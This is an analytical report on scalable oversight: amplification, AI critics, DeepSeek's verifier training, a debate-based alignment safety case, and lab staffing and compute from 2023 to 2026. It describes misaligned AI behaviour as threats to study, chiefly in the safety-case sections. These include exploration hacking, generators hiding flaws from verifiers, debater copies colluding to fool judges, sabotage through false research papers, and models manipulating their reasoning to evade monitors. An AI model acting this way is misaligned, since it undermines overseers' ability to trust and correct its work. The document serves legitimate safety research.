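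### Whether long reasoning is amplification under another name

Current AI systems do many of the things amplification called for. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. In a multi-agent system, one model divides up the work, copies of it handle the parts, and the first model combines the results. Christiano and colleagues didn't require the copies to run in parallel, so a single model that answers its own subquestions one after another fits their description quite well. Training the model afterward to give the same answers with less work resembles the last step of the loop.

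Reasoning models usually have a different training target from amplification. Christiano and colleagues compared amplification to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by searching for better moves than it would have played without searching, then learning to imitate them. AlphaZero's search aimed at an outside objective, winning the game, whereas amplification's objective comes only from how a person splits questions and combines answers. A reasoning model rewarded for matching an answer key is closer to AlphaZero.

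In amplification, each piece of work is supposed to be something a person would ask for and use, which is the reason to trust the steps. Outcome training removes that reason because it makes any step that leads to a high score more likely, whether or not the step is sound. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers in mathematics still often write invalid proofs, and often declare wrong proofs valid even when the flaws are obvious.

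In the book project, by contrast, each summary was rewarded only for how well it summarized the text the model was given, and no reward passed from the whole-book summary down to the chapters. The model therefore gained nothing by inventing a plot twist in chapter 3 to make the final summary more satisfying. Suppose instead that a team of AI agents writes the example paper and all of them are rewarded for how good the finished paper looks. The agent that checks for leaked test questions then gets a higher reward if it doesn't find any.

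The resemblance is mostly in how the systems work when they are running, but the safety argument was about how they are trained. A developer could still train a multi-agent system one step at a time, with a person's approval of each step as the target. That would cost more and give up any performance that comes from steps nobody would have approved.

### Critiques written by models

Critiques are a simpler method. A person reads a model's list of possible flaws in an answer, then rates the answer as usual. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries that answered a question about a text. One summary said that a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

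People found about 50% more flaws, in little extra time, when they had eight model-written critiques to choose from. The researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, which readers found 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers of the flawed summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted readers, which suggests that assisted readers weren't simply accepting bad criticism.

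Larger models' answers were harder to critique, partly because they had fewer flaws. People found a flaw in more than 85% of the weakest models' answers and in less than 70% of the best models' answers. But even when people had found a flaw, model critics were less likely to write a helpful critique of a larger model's answer. In this study, skill at critiquing grew faster with model size than the difficulty of critiquing the answers did, so larger models were better overall at critiquing themselves. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this to continue, and didn't know whether it would hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning to write both the answers and the critiques.

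They also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. Models seemed to detect problems that they didn't describe, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

OpenAI's next study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), used code. Contractors hid bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of those programs. The researchers used the ratings to train a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT. It caught far more of the hidden bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although those contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

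CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did, and versions that found more real bugs tended to report more false ones. When a contractor edited CriticGPT's draft, together they caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. Nobody knows how many false reports are acceptable for each additional real bug found, because finding out would require a separate training process for each setting.

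The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique rated the answer substantially lower 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors did so only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, but it suggests that ordinary ratings miss many problems.

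McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but cautioned that critics may introduce new biases while removing some human ones, and that training can exploit any consistent bias. They also used short programs and didn't study errors spread over many lines, which is how a leak in 60,000 lines of code might look.

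### A critic for the critic

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further and let an AI critic supply the reward for training a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. No program can check such proofs, but experts mostly agree on whether they are right, so the task falls between crisp and fuzzy.

The team started with 17,503 competition problems. Experts scored a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the team trained a model, the verifier, to list each proof's problems and predict its score. But the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and making up the reasons. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier on experts' ratings of the verifier's critiques. It rates whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by that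 rating. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. But the meta-verifier measured that improvement, so some of it could come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are better.

Next, a generator learned to write proofs and to assess each one honestly. If its output has the right format, its reward is:

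reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The formula corrects this as long as the verifier is right. The table shows the highest reward available for a fatally flawed proof:

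| | Generator admits the flaw | Generator claims the proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier finds the flaw | 0.24 | 0 |
| Verifier misses the flaw | 0.76 | 1 |

If the verifier misses a flaw, the generator gets more reward by not reporting it. Weak-to-strong training has the same problem with flaws the teacher can't see, and this is the case that matters most for supervising a superhuman system.

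The verifier has to keep up as the generator improves. For each new proof, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times and used repeated meta-verification to discard false complaints. The proof received the lowest score if enough valid complaints remained and counted as correct if none did. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced the human experts, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

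Running the verifier repeatedly helps catch flaws that it sometimes detects. If it has a 5% chance of detecting a particular flaw, 64 independent attempts will catch it about 96% of the time. More attempts don't help with a kind of flaw it never detects, and the bad proof becomes training data for the next verifier, labeled as correct. The generator and the verifier also start each round from closely related versions of the same model, so they probably miss many of the same flaws.

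With a lot of computing at test time, the model still solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and where it failed, it could usually identify what was wrong. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems, but that result is less convincing because DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading.

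Li and colleagues call this a debate-like training protocol, and it does have a critic and another model that challenges the critic. But there is no weaker judge to persuade, and the critic is rewarded for matching expert or automatic labels rather than for beating the proof's author. That may be an advantage, because the critics in debate training learned to condemn correct solutions, while this critic loses reward for inventing problems.

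McAleese and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight, which helps a human judge assess answers, from self-correction, which uses critiques to improve the answers. By this definition, DeepSeek's work was scalable oversight only while its experts labelled proofs with the help of the verifier's critiques. The final pipeline had no human judge to help, and its stated purpose was to develop more capable mathematical AI. Still, it is the best evidence so far that AI critics can supervise a large training run on work that no program can check. It would be better evidence about oversight if the team had trained the verifier only on proofs that weak judges could mark, and then had experts grade the rest.

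### What developers have documented

The public record is clearer about what developers have tried than about what they routinely do:

| Developer | What it has published | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A model trained with an AI verifier's scores as reward (Shao and colleagues) | That the same method works outside mathematics |
| OpenAI | Tests of critics on ChatGPT training data (McAleese and colleagues) | That ratings made with critics improved a released model |
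| Google DeepMind | A debate-training experiment, and an expectation that AI judges will supply rewards (Kenton and colleagues) | That its main models already train this way |

In what the Google DeepMind team calls its "current best-guess model of future AI development", people would write the rules of the debate and audit the results, but would not rate the work themselves. An AI agent's attempt at one task can run to millions of tokens, and people can't rate such attempts fast enough for training. Other developers probably already use AI judges for similar reasons, but this is an inference from the cost of human ratings, not from a description of how any particular model was trained.

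Even a full description would not show how much the critics helped. Suppose a developer's system card, the safety report published with a new model, states that AI critics graded much of the model's training and that the model cheats half as often as the previous one. The new model probably also had different training data, more computing power and better-built tests. To isolate the critics' contribution, the developer would have to train a second version the same way but without them. McAleese and colleagues considered such a comparison ideal but too expensive. DeepSeek reports the success of its whole pipeline, which doesn't show how much the critic of the critic contributed.

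The developer also chooses what to measure and publish. If it added critics to improve performance, it will naturally report performance, but a model that solves more problems isn't necessarily more honest about the ones it can't solve. DeepSeek's self-assessments are a partial exception, because experts' grades provided some check on whether the model recognized its own failures.

Failures in deployed models are easier to interpret than successes. If a developer trains a model with AI critics and the model still cheats on coding tests, the critics weren't enough to prevent it, whatever else changed. Bowkis and colleagues cite cheating and false claims by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but these would count against AI critics only if we knew that critics had graded that kind of work during training.

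## What a safety case built on debate must show

A developer that had trained an AI research agent by debate would still need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of AISI wrote out such an argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) and marked where they had no evidence. In their example, the developer uses the agent for its own AI research, and the main danger is that the agent sabotages this research, for example by reporting false results.

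The agent works in an offline data centre. Developers send it questions that would each take a person 5 to 15 days. It runs for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, then the developers reset the data centre. A second copy of the model can't run code and only advises the developers. The safety case needs a separate argument for this copy, because it could manipulate the people it talks to.

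Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. They make four key claims, in this order:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

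At a global equilibrium, neither debater could earn more reward on average by changing its own behaviour, however large the change. At a local equilibrium, small changes don't help but a large one might.

### Reaching the equilibrium

To support the first claim, a developer needs a proof that models of realistic size can play the equilibrium. The theorem for prover-estimator debate provides one for questions that have stable arguments. The developer also needs signs that training has converged, such as a reward that has stopped rising, and a reason to believe it has converged to the global equilibrium.

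There is very little evidence for this last part, and Buhl and colleagues call it weak. They point out that an algorithm can quickly solve games of this type when a table can list every strategy, which is impossible for a language model. Later training experiments show that a flat reward curve can be misleading. In Google DeepMind's runs, the critic stopped improving early, although it could often recognize mistakes that it couldn't convince the judge to accept.

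A model could also cause a flat curve on purpose. Suppose the critic of the example paper knows which file leaks the test questions but never mentions it. The objection would win the debate, but training can't reward an objection the critic never makes, so the reward levels off and the run looks finished. This is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately limits what it tries to influence what it learns from training. Buhl and colleagues guess that this is the main way training settles on the wrong equilibrium, but they call this "mostly a hunch".

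The case therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. Nobody knows how to get one. One idea is to let an older, trusted model make many attempts at each debate and keep the best. If the trusted model finds a winning objection and the new model never does, the new model is passing up reward. But this test can't show whether the new model is fully using abilities that the trusted model lacks, which are the ones that worry developers most. Another idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, its opponent probably had no strong arguments left to find. But the reward could also barely fall because the opponent is holding back.

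An advantage of this approach is that whether a model could have earned more reward is a fairly precise question, whereas scheming is hard to define. But the approach is useful only if the reward is accurate, because otherwise more exploration just helps the model find the judge's mistakes.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reported the first experiments on the problem. Models deliberately built to hold back on certain tasks resisted reinforcement learning, although monitors could detect them. Further training on correct examples restored the hidden abilities, but that remedy is hard to apply to work that nobody can check, since there may be no correct examples. The paper also reported that current frontier models can reason about holding back when they know enough about their training, but are less inclined to act on it. So the danger is plausible, but there's no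 sign yet that it has spoiled a real training run. In his 2025 talk, Pfau said that researchers were "pretty far from" training algorithms that come with evidence against exploration hacking.

### Whether the equilibrium is honest

Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the second claim uses a hypothetical procedure, M, as the standard. M would write out every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about the end point of each line of argument. Running M would take far too much computation. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

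The first half has the best evidence in the case, since prover-estimator debate and block-sensitivity debate are both proven to resist obfuscation when arguments are stable. It is unknown whether real research questions usually have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues left the space for that evidence blank.

The second half is much weaker, because M can be wrong even if every debate goes perfectly. A debater might change the meaning of a word between subclaims, as with "the iceberg", and a judge who sees only one end point wouldn't notice. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which dealt with this trick in the human debates. Some truths may also have no step-by-step argument, especially in AI research, where plans often depend on taste.

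The systematic errors of the judges, and of the AI model that simulates them, must also be small. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges on debates with known answers. They acknowledge that good results in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, and that nobody knows how small the errors need to be. The 58.6% accuracy of the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment would be far too low, but trained judges might do much better on the small questions that end a recursive debate.

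Experiments with AI judges test only part of this claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives a weak judge more accurate verdicts to use as rewards. Its debaters were not trained to debate, so there was no equilibrium to examine.

### Staying honest in use

An agent might be honest in training but behave differently in deployment, either because the work is unfamiliar or because it was only pretending to be honest. The safety case addresses this by continuing to train the agent throughout deployment. The developer uses debate to assess every answer and action, and updates the model at regular intervals with the same reward as before. The agent's final paper also has to pass several debates in a row.

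The developer would need evidence that updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model. No published experiment on debate training continued the training while the agent was in use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no frontier laboratory has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. Kenton and colleagues' plan to discard the critic after training wouldn't fit this safety case, which needs the critic for as long as the agent is in use.

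### Why single mistakes must be cheap

Continued training corrects mistakes only after they happen, so the fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues give a formula for the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned agent. Leaving out constant factors, it is at most:

loss = ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions between updates, and T is the total number of decisions. With a million decisions, an update after every ten and an error rate of 0.1%, the first term is 10,000ρ and the second is 1,000ρ. More frequent updates reduce the first term but not the second. A developer can accept losses of this size if the worst mistake wastes an hour of computing, but even one mistake is too many if it could let an agent escape from the data centre.

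The agent could do harm by writing a false paper, putting malicious code in its output, or escaping. The published case analyzes only the first. It assumes that the agent makes every error as harmful as it can, then argues that effective sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can get away with in one run. If a run has 10,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, the agent takes ten bad actions on average, so sabotage that requires 30 would be unlikely.

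A low average error rate can still include a disastrous run. An agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs and takes only bad actions in the next has an error rate of 0.1%. The developer therefore has to know how mistakes cluster as well as how common they are. No published threat model gives the number of bad actions needed for sabotage, and online training could reduce that number by making the agent more capable.

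It is also doubtful that a research paper is low-stakes. If developers use the agent's papers to decide whether the next model is safe, one convincing false paper could lead them to deploy a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the safety case's four authors, have the same worry about automated alignment research in general. The repeated debates on the final paper are meant to prevent such a deployment, but they won't catch an error that the judge always misses.

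Buhl and colleagues accept that the low-stakes assumption probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope early systems, used in careful conditions, could do the research needed to make later ones safe. They also suggest holding debates about many candidate actions before the agent takes any. This would reduce the number of bad actions but would not make each one less harmful.

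### Collusion between copies

Both debaters are usually copies of one model. If both were trying to get a flawed paper past the judge, the critic could raise only weak objections, and the paper would seem to have survived criticism. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AI systems try as hard as they can to win. They warn that already somewhat misaligned models "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". Debate training therefore has to start with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and keep them from learning to collude during training.

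The rewards help with the second part, because a critic that goes easy on the solver gets less reward. If even a few of the critic's attempts contain the real objection, training will reinforce them. If none do, training has no examples to reinforce, and the collusion amounts to exploration hacking by both debaters at once. An exploration guarantee would rule this out. Without one, the evidence about the starting model has to come from somewhere other than debate.

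In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether frontier models sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no sabotage in four models. This is mildly reassuring about the models a developer might start from today. It is weaker evidence about a more capable model, which might behave well because it recognizes the test.

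Copies can also collude across runs. Resetting the data centre stops one run from leaving messages for the next, provided the agent can't interfere with the reset. But copies of the same model may not need messages, because each could work out that the others will reason as it does. They could all slightly overstate a new model's honesty scores, so that no single paper would be badly wrong but together the papers would push the developer toward the wrong conclusion. The AI model that stands in for human judges might also collude. Buhl and colleagues suggest showing that it isn't capable of such deception, but they don't know whether that argument would work for a judge capable enough to be useful.

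### Correct verdicts with side effects

All four claims are about correct answers, but a debater that answers correctly still chooses which facts to mention and how to present them. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though the debate isn't about the cause. They show mathematically that a debate's transcript can reveal information unrelated to the question without making the verdict less reliable, and that small disclosures can add up over many rounds. They propose letting the critic object to a persistent slant across several rounds, which makes the slant harder to hide but doesn't keep the transcript confidential and gives the judge more to check.

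The result comes from a mathematical model, with no test on language models. It doesn't contradict the proofs that honesty wins, but it does mean that they cover less than a developer might assume. Pfau had raised a related concern in 2025, that over many questions an agent could steer developers away from a promising line of research even though each of its answers looked reasonable. At the time, AISI was working on ways to make the choice among equally good answers effectively random, so that an agent couldn't use it for its own purposes.

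### Progress since 2025

Buhl and colleagues concluded that their argument "is not strong with current techniques" and listed five areas for further work. Published progress by October 2026 is uneven:

| Area | Progress |
|---|---|
| Better debate protocols | A corrected proof for prover-estimator debate, and a simpler protocol that still needs stable arguments |
| Experiments on debate in practice | More accurate answers in competition mathematics, as long as critiques are short |
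| Exploration hacking | Test models that resist training, but no exploration guarantee |
| High-stakes settings | No result that would extend the case |
| How honest answers lead to aligned actions | No result that would settle the question |

No revised version of the case seems to have come out. In a criticism from outside the field, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*) object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished system at the point of deployment, whereas engineers start the safety case for an aircraft or nuclear plant during design and maintain it until the system is retired. The objection applies less to the debate case, which depends on how the agent was trained, but it too covers little of what is decided before debate training begins. OpenAI's 2026 proposal on safety cases for training runs would at least move the argument earlier.

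Bowkis and colleagues themselves raised the more serious doubt in May 2026, writing that existing protocols such as debate "may not work" for overall safety assessments because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each have a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and a new model is dangerous only if all ten are wrong. The chance of danger is 1 in 59,049 if their errors are independent, but it rises to 1 in 3 if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave and so are right or wrong together.

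This wouldn't necessarily cause prover-estimator debate to give a wrong answer, because its stability condition has to hold however the errors coincide. But under that condition, the ten papers together provide no more evidence than one of them. A developer who wanted more confidence would have to establish how independent the papers' errors are, a fuzzy question that people may also misjudge.

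## Staff, compute and stated commitment at the laboratories, 2023 to 2026

Many of the gaps in that safety case, such as the missing exploration guarantee, will take people and computing power to fill. In 2023 OpenAI promised a great deal of both to a team that it closed within a year, which raises the question of whether the laboratories have given up on these methods. But a company can close a team while keeping its researchers on the same problem, and it can also change a team's work without changing its name. Teams, headcounts, computing budgets, publications and official statements can therefore give conflicting evidence about a laboratory's commitment.

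### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then scale up its work with large amounts of computing power.

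Scalable oversight, part of the first step, would supply the training signal for the automated researcher on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. The team would also study how models generalize to tasks that people can't supervise at all. To succeed by OpenAI's standard, it would need evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved.

Leike said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The new team's best-known result was the weak-to-strong paper by Burns and colleagues, published in December 2023. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the ten-month-old team and reassigning them within the company, according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised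 20% of its computing power* (2024).

OpenAI had pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate this, and suggested several possible readings:

| Reading of the pledge | Share of the July 2023 compute due in the first year |
|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% |
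| Very little for three years, then most of it in the fourth | 1–2% at most |

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn anonymously that it never got close to 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* in 2026 put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

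That figure fits the last row of the table, which gives OpenAI a weak argument that it had not yet broken its pledge when it closed the team. A plan to spend most of the compute in the fourth year makes little sense for a team that was closed within the first. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any account of what it spent on the problem afterwards.

The pledge was also for a fixed amount of compute, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as OpenAI grows. If OpenAI now has ten times as much compute as in July 2023, 20% of the 2023 amount is only 2% of today's total, and even full delivery by 2027 would fall far short of 20% of the company's current compute.

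Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly answered Leike's criticism by describing their approach to safety. As Kahn summarizes it, they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to making future models safe.

### The people who left

Fortune (2024) listed further departures that August, including Collin Burns, who led the weak-to-strong paper, and Jeffrey Wu, who led the book-summary project and helped lead the first large study of AI critiques. Another alignment researcher, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, and a cofounder, John Schulman, also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks, and that about 16 of them remained.

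Kokotajlo's estimate covers all long-term safety work, so it doesn't show how many people still worked on oversight. In such a small field, knowing who left is probably more informative than knowing the total. Within a few months, OpenAI lost the people who had led its main experiments on critiques, weak supervision and dividing up tasks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, had already left.

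Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He also sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He co-invented both debate and amplification, and can now question the company's leaders about oversight. His appointment may matter a lot for governance, but it doesn't add researchers to work on debate.

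### OpenAI's teams in 2026

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 and that the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports the departures of Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics.

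These departures are a bad sign for safety at OpenAI, but weak evidence about debate, amplification and weak-to-strong methods. According to The Next Web, Heidecke worked on model alignment, rule-based rewards and tests for dangerous capabilities.

The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, which also seems doubtful. In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) quotes the company's description of the team's purpose, which was to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI uses the same phrase for its Alignment team in *Researcher, Alignment*, a job advertisement still online in November 2026. So technical alignment research continued after Mission Alignment closed.

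Job advertisements describe four teams whose work comes close to the old agenda:

- The Alignment team's duties include designing "scalable oversight methods", along with evaluations, robustness tests and ways of using AI in alignment research.
- The Alignment Oversight team builds systems that monitor the actions of AI agents and review their code, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*. It also studies how to use what these systems find to train later models. Projects usually run for three to six months.
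- A third team asks whether people or other models can follow a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, well enough "to support scalable oversight". In OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, the company adds that it already uses such monitoring on its largest reinforcement learning runs.
- OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* is for a team that works on honesty, including "confessions", in which a model reports its own failures.

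OpenAI doesn't seem to publish headcounts for these teams, and the advertisements show only that it wants to hire. Still, it clearly hasn't abandoned scalable oversight. At least three of the four advertisements use the term, and one team has "oversight" in its name.

Superalignment aimed to judge work that people can't check, whereas much of the newer research aims to catch agents that misbehave. In the example paper with the leaked test questions, a monitor that reads the agent's actions and reasoning could well detect the agent deliberately copying test questions into the training data. If the agent mixed up two files by accident, its reasoning would contain no sign of bad intent, and the monitor would have to find the mistake itself. Code review by a good enough model might find it. Debate and critiques were supposed to find such mistakes reliably.

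OpenAI's leaders also describe monitoring as the priority. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment techniques work. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, as Sutskever was when Superalignment began. His long essay on alignment mentions neither debate nor scalable oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has sections on sandboxes during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use, and on safeguards for released models.

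According to Pachocki, OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, the new priority, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman have since proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. Such a limit would keep the gap between supervisor and system small, so developers could manage without a method that works across a large gap.

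OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position. This is a real and probably expensive commitment, but a company can spend heavily on containing and monitoring its models while spending little on learning to judge their work.

### Anthropic

Leike moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, according to Fortune's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light* (2025). Part of OpenAI's 2023 plan seems to have moved there too. In Anthropic's April 2026 study, copies of Claude searched for better weak-to-strong methods. The study combined two things OpenAI had wanted, automated alignment researchers and better use of weak supervision. Kirchner co-wrote the follow-up study.

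Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a program can score it. The company also said that if the agents found methods that worked in many areas, it could use those methods to train the agents on fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. OpenAI had a similar idea in 2023. Anthropic also suggested that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them, which would make good oversight more valuable.

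The study is a modest commitment, however. It came from the Anthropic Fellows programme, whose projects all use open-weight models. The agents' work was cheap, and only one trial used a production model. We can infer little from it about what Anthropic's permanent staff do or how much compute they get.

In the same announcement, made less than four years before 2030, Anthropic wrote that scalable oversight has "largely been discussed in theoretical, rather than practical, terms". This seems unfair given the experiments of the previous four years, including the company's own sandwiching study of 2022, but it fits the public record of how developers train and check their main models fairly well. Anthropic added that this might change soon as models write more code than people can follow.

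### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has the strongest record of continuing the work under a recognizable name. Its AGI safety team grew out of two earlier groups, one called Scalable Alignment. In early 2025, the team said its alignment research had two main parts, amplified oversight (its term for scalable oversight) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models). Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Google Deepmind* lists amplified oversight first among the company's safety teams.

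The Amplified Oversight team signed the August 2026 post on debate training. Kenton and colleagues say there that they plan to continue the work, especially on debate for fuzzy tasks and on ways to stop critics from hacking the judge. The company's researchers have written or co-written substantial work on debate every year since 2024: the study of nine tasks, then prover-estimator debate, then the training experiment and new theory.

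A publication count can easily miss Google DeepMind's continuing work on debate. The Shallow Review lists 14 outputs from the company for 2025, and none has "debate" or "oversight" in its title. Several are about interpretability, and two are about monitoring chains of thought. But the page directs readers elsewhere for scalable oversight, and it omits the prover-estimator debate paper even though it names that paper's lead author, Jonah Brown-Cohen, among the company's researchers.

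The team had hoped to show by the end of 2025 that some form of debate beats strong baselines on a realistic, difficult task. The training result came eight months later and used competition mathematics, so whether it meets that goal depends on what counts as realistic. The team had expected to miss one or two of its six goals for the year, so this delay is not a serious failure.

Lack of compute doesn't seem to be the reason. Google DeepMind's safety team said in early 2025 that compute wasn't holding back any of its projects and that it was much shorter of people. The team said this in a hiring post, where it had a reason to sound positive, but the contrast with Superalignment is still large. Like OpenAI, the team planned a lot of new work on monitoring, but unlike OpenAI, it visibly continued its debate research as well.

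Meta and xAI don't seem to have a named team for debate, amplification or weak-to-strong generalization, but they may still use AI judges or critics in training. DeepSeek built one of the most developed AI critics on record while trying to improve its models' mathematical ability, so a search for safety teams would have missed it.

### Research outside the laboratories

Outside the companies, the most explicit commitment to debate comes from the UK government's AISI, whose alignment team wrote the debate safety case. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which supports outside researchers. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the project's research agenda, calls debate "among the most promising candidates" for overseeing highly capable models, but states that every existing protocol falls short in some way.

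The agenda lists ten open problems about debate. One is to find a protocol that stops debaters from withholding their best arguments during training. Another is whether debaters can be kept from exploiting mistakes that most people make. A third concerns prover-estimator debate, where the proof that the estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. AISI thinks the exponential time is probably unavoidable but asks for a proof or a counterexample. Block-sensitivity debate, which came later, avoids this problem because it has no estimator.

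A list of open problems like this sustains a research programme and makes it easier for newcomers to join. It is much less useful as a measure of effort, since a listed problem may attract ten researchers or none. AISI also doesn't train frontier models, so it can't carry out the final test of readiness itself. Irving, who was closely involved in AISI's work on debate, has left for Resolution.

Fewer people work on weak-to-strong generalization. The Shallow Review estimates that 2 to 20 full-time equivalents worked on it in 2025, where two people who each spend half their time on it count as one.

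The range is wide because it is hard to know how researchers divide their time. The review lists four papers with 21 different authors, which would amount to about two full-time researchers if each author spent a tenth of the year on the subject, and about 20 if each spent nearly the whole year on it. Joshua Engels, one of the three researchers the review names, also appears to have co-authored two of the interpretability papers on its Google DeepMind list, so even the named specialists may not work on the subject full-time.

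There doesn't seem to be an earlier estimate made the same way, so the figure can't show a decline. Even the top of the range, twenty people, is fewer than the Superalignment team had when it closed, although only some of that team worked on weak-to-strong generalization.

### Downgraded or absorbed

The case for a downgrade rests mainly on OpenAI. The company gave the team far less compute than outsiders expected, closed it, lost the people who had led the research, and now describes a different method as its main approach. Altman also distanced himself from much of traditional AI safety thinking in comments to the *New Yorker*, according to Tech Brew. None of this evidence is conclusive alone, but all of it supports a downgrade.

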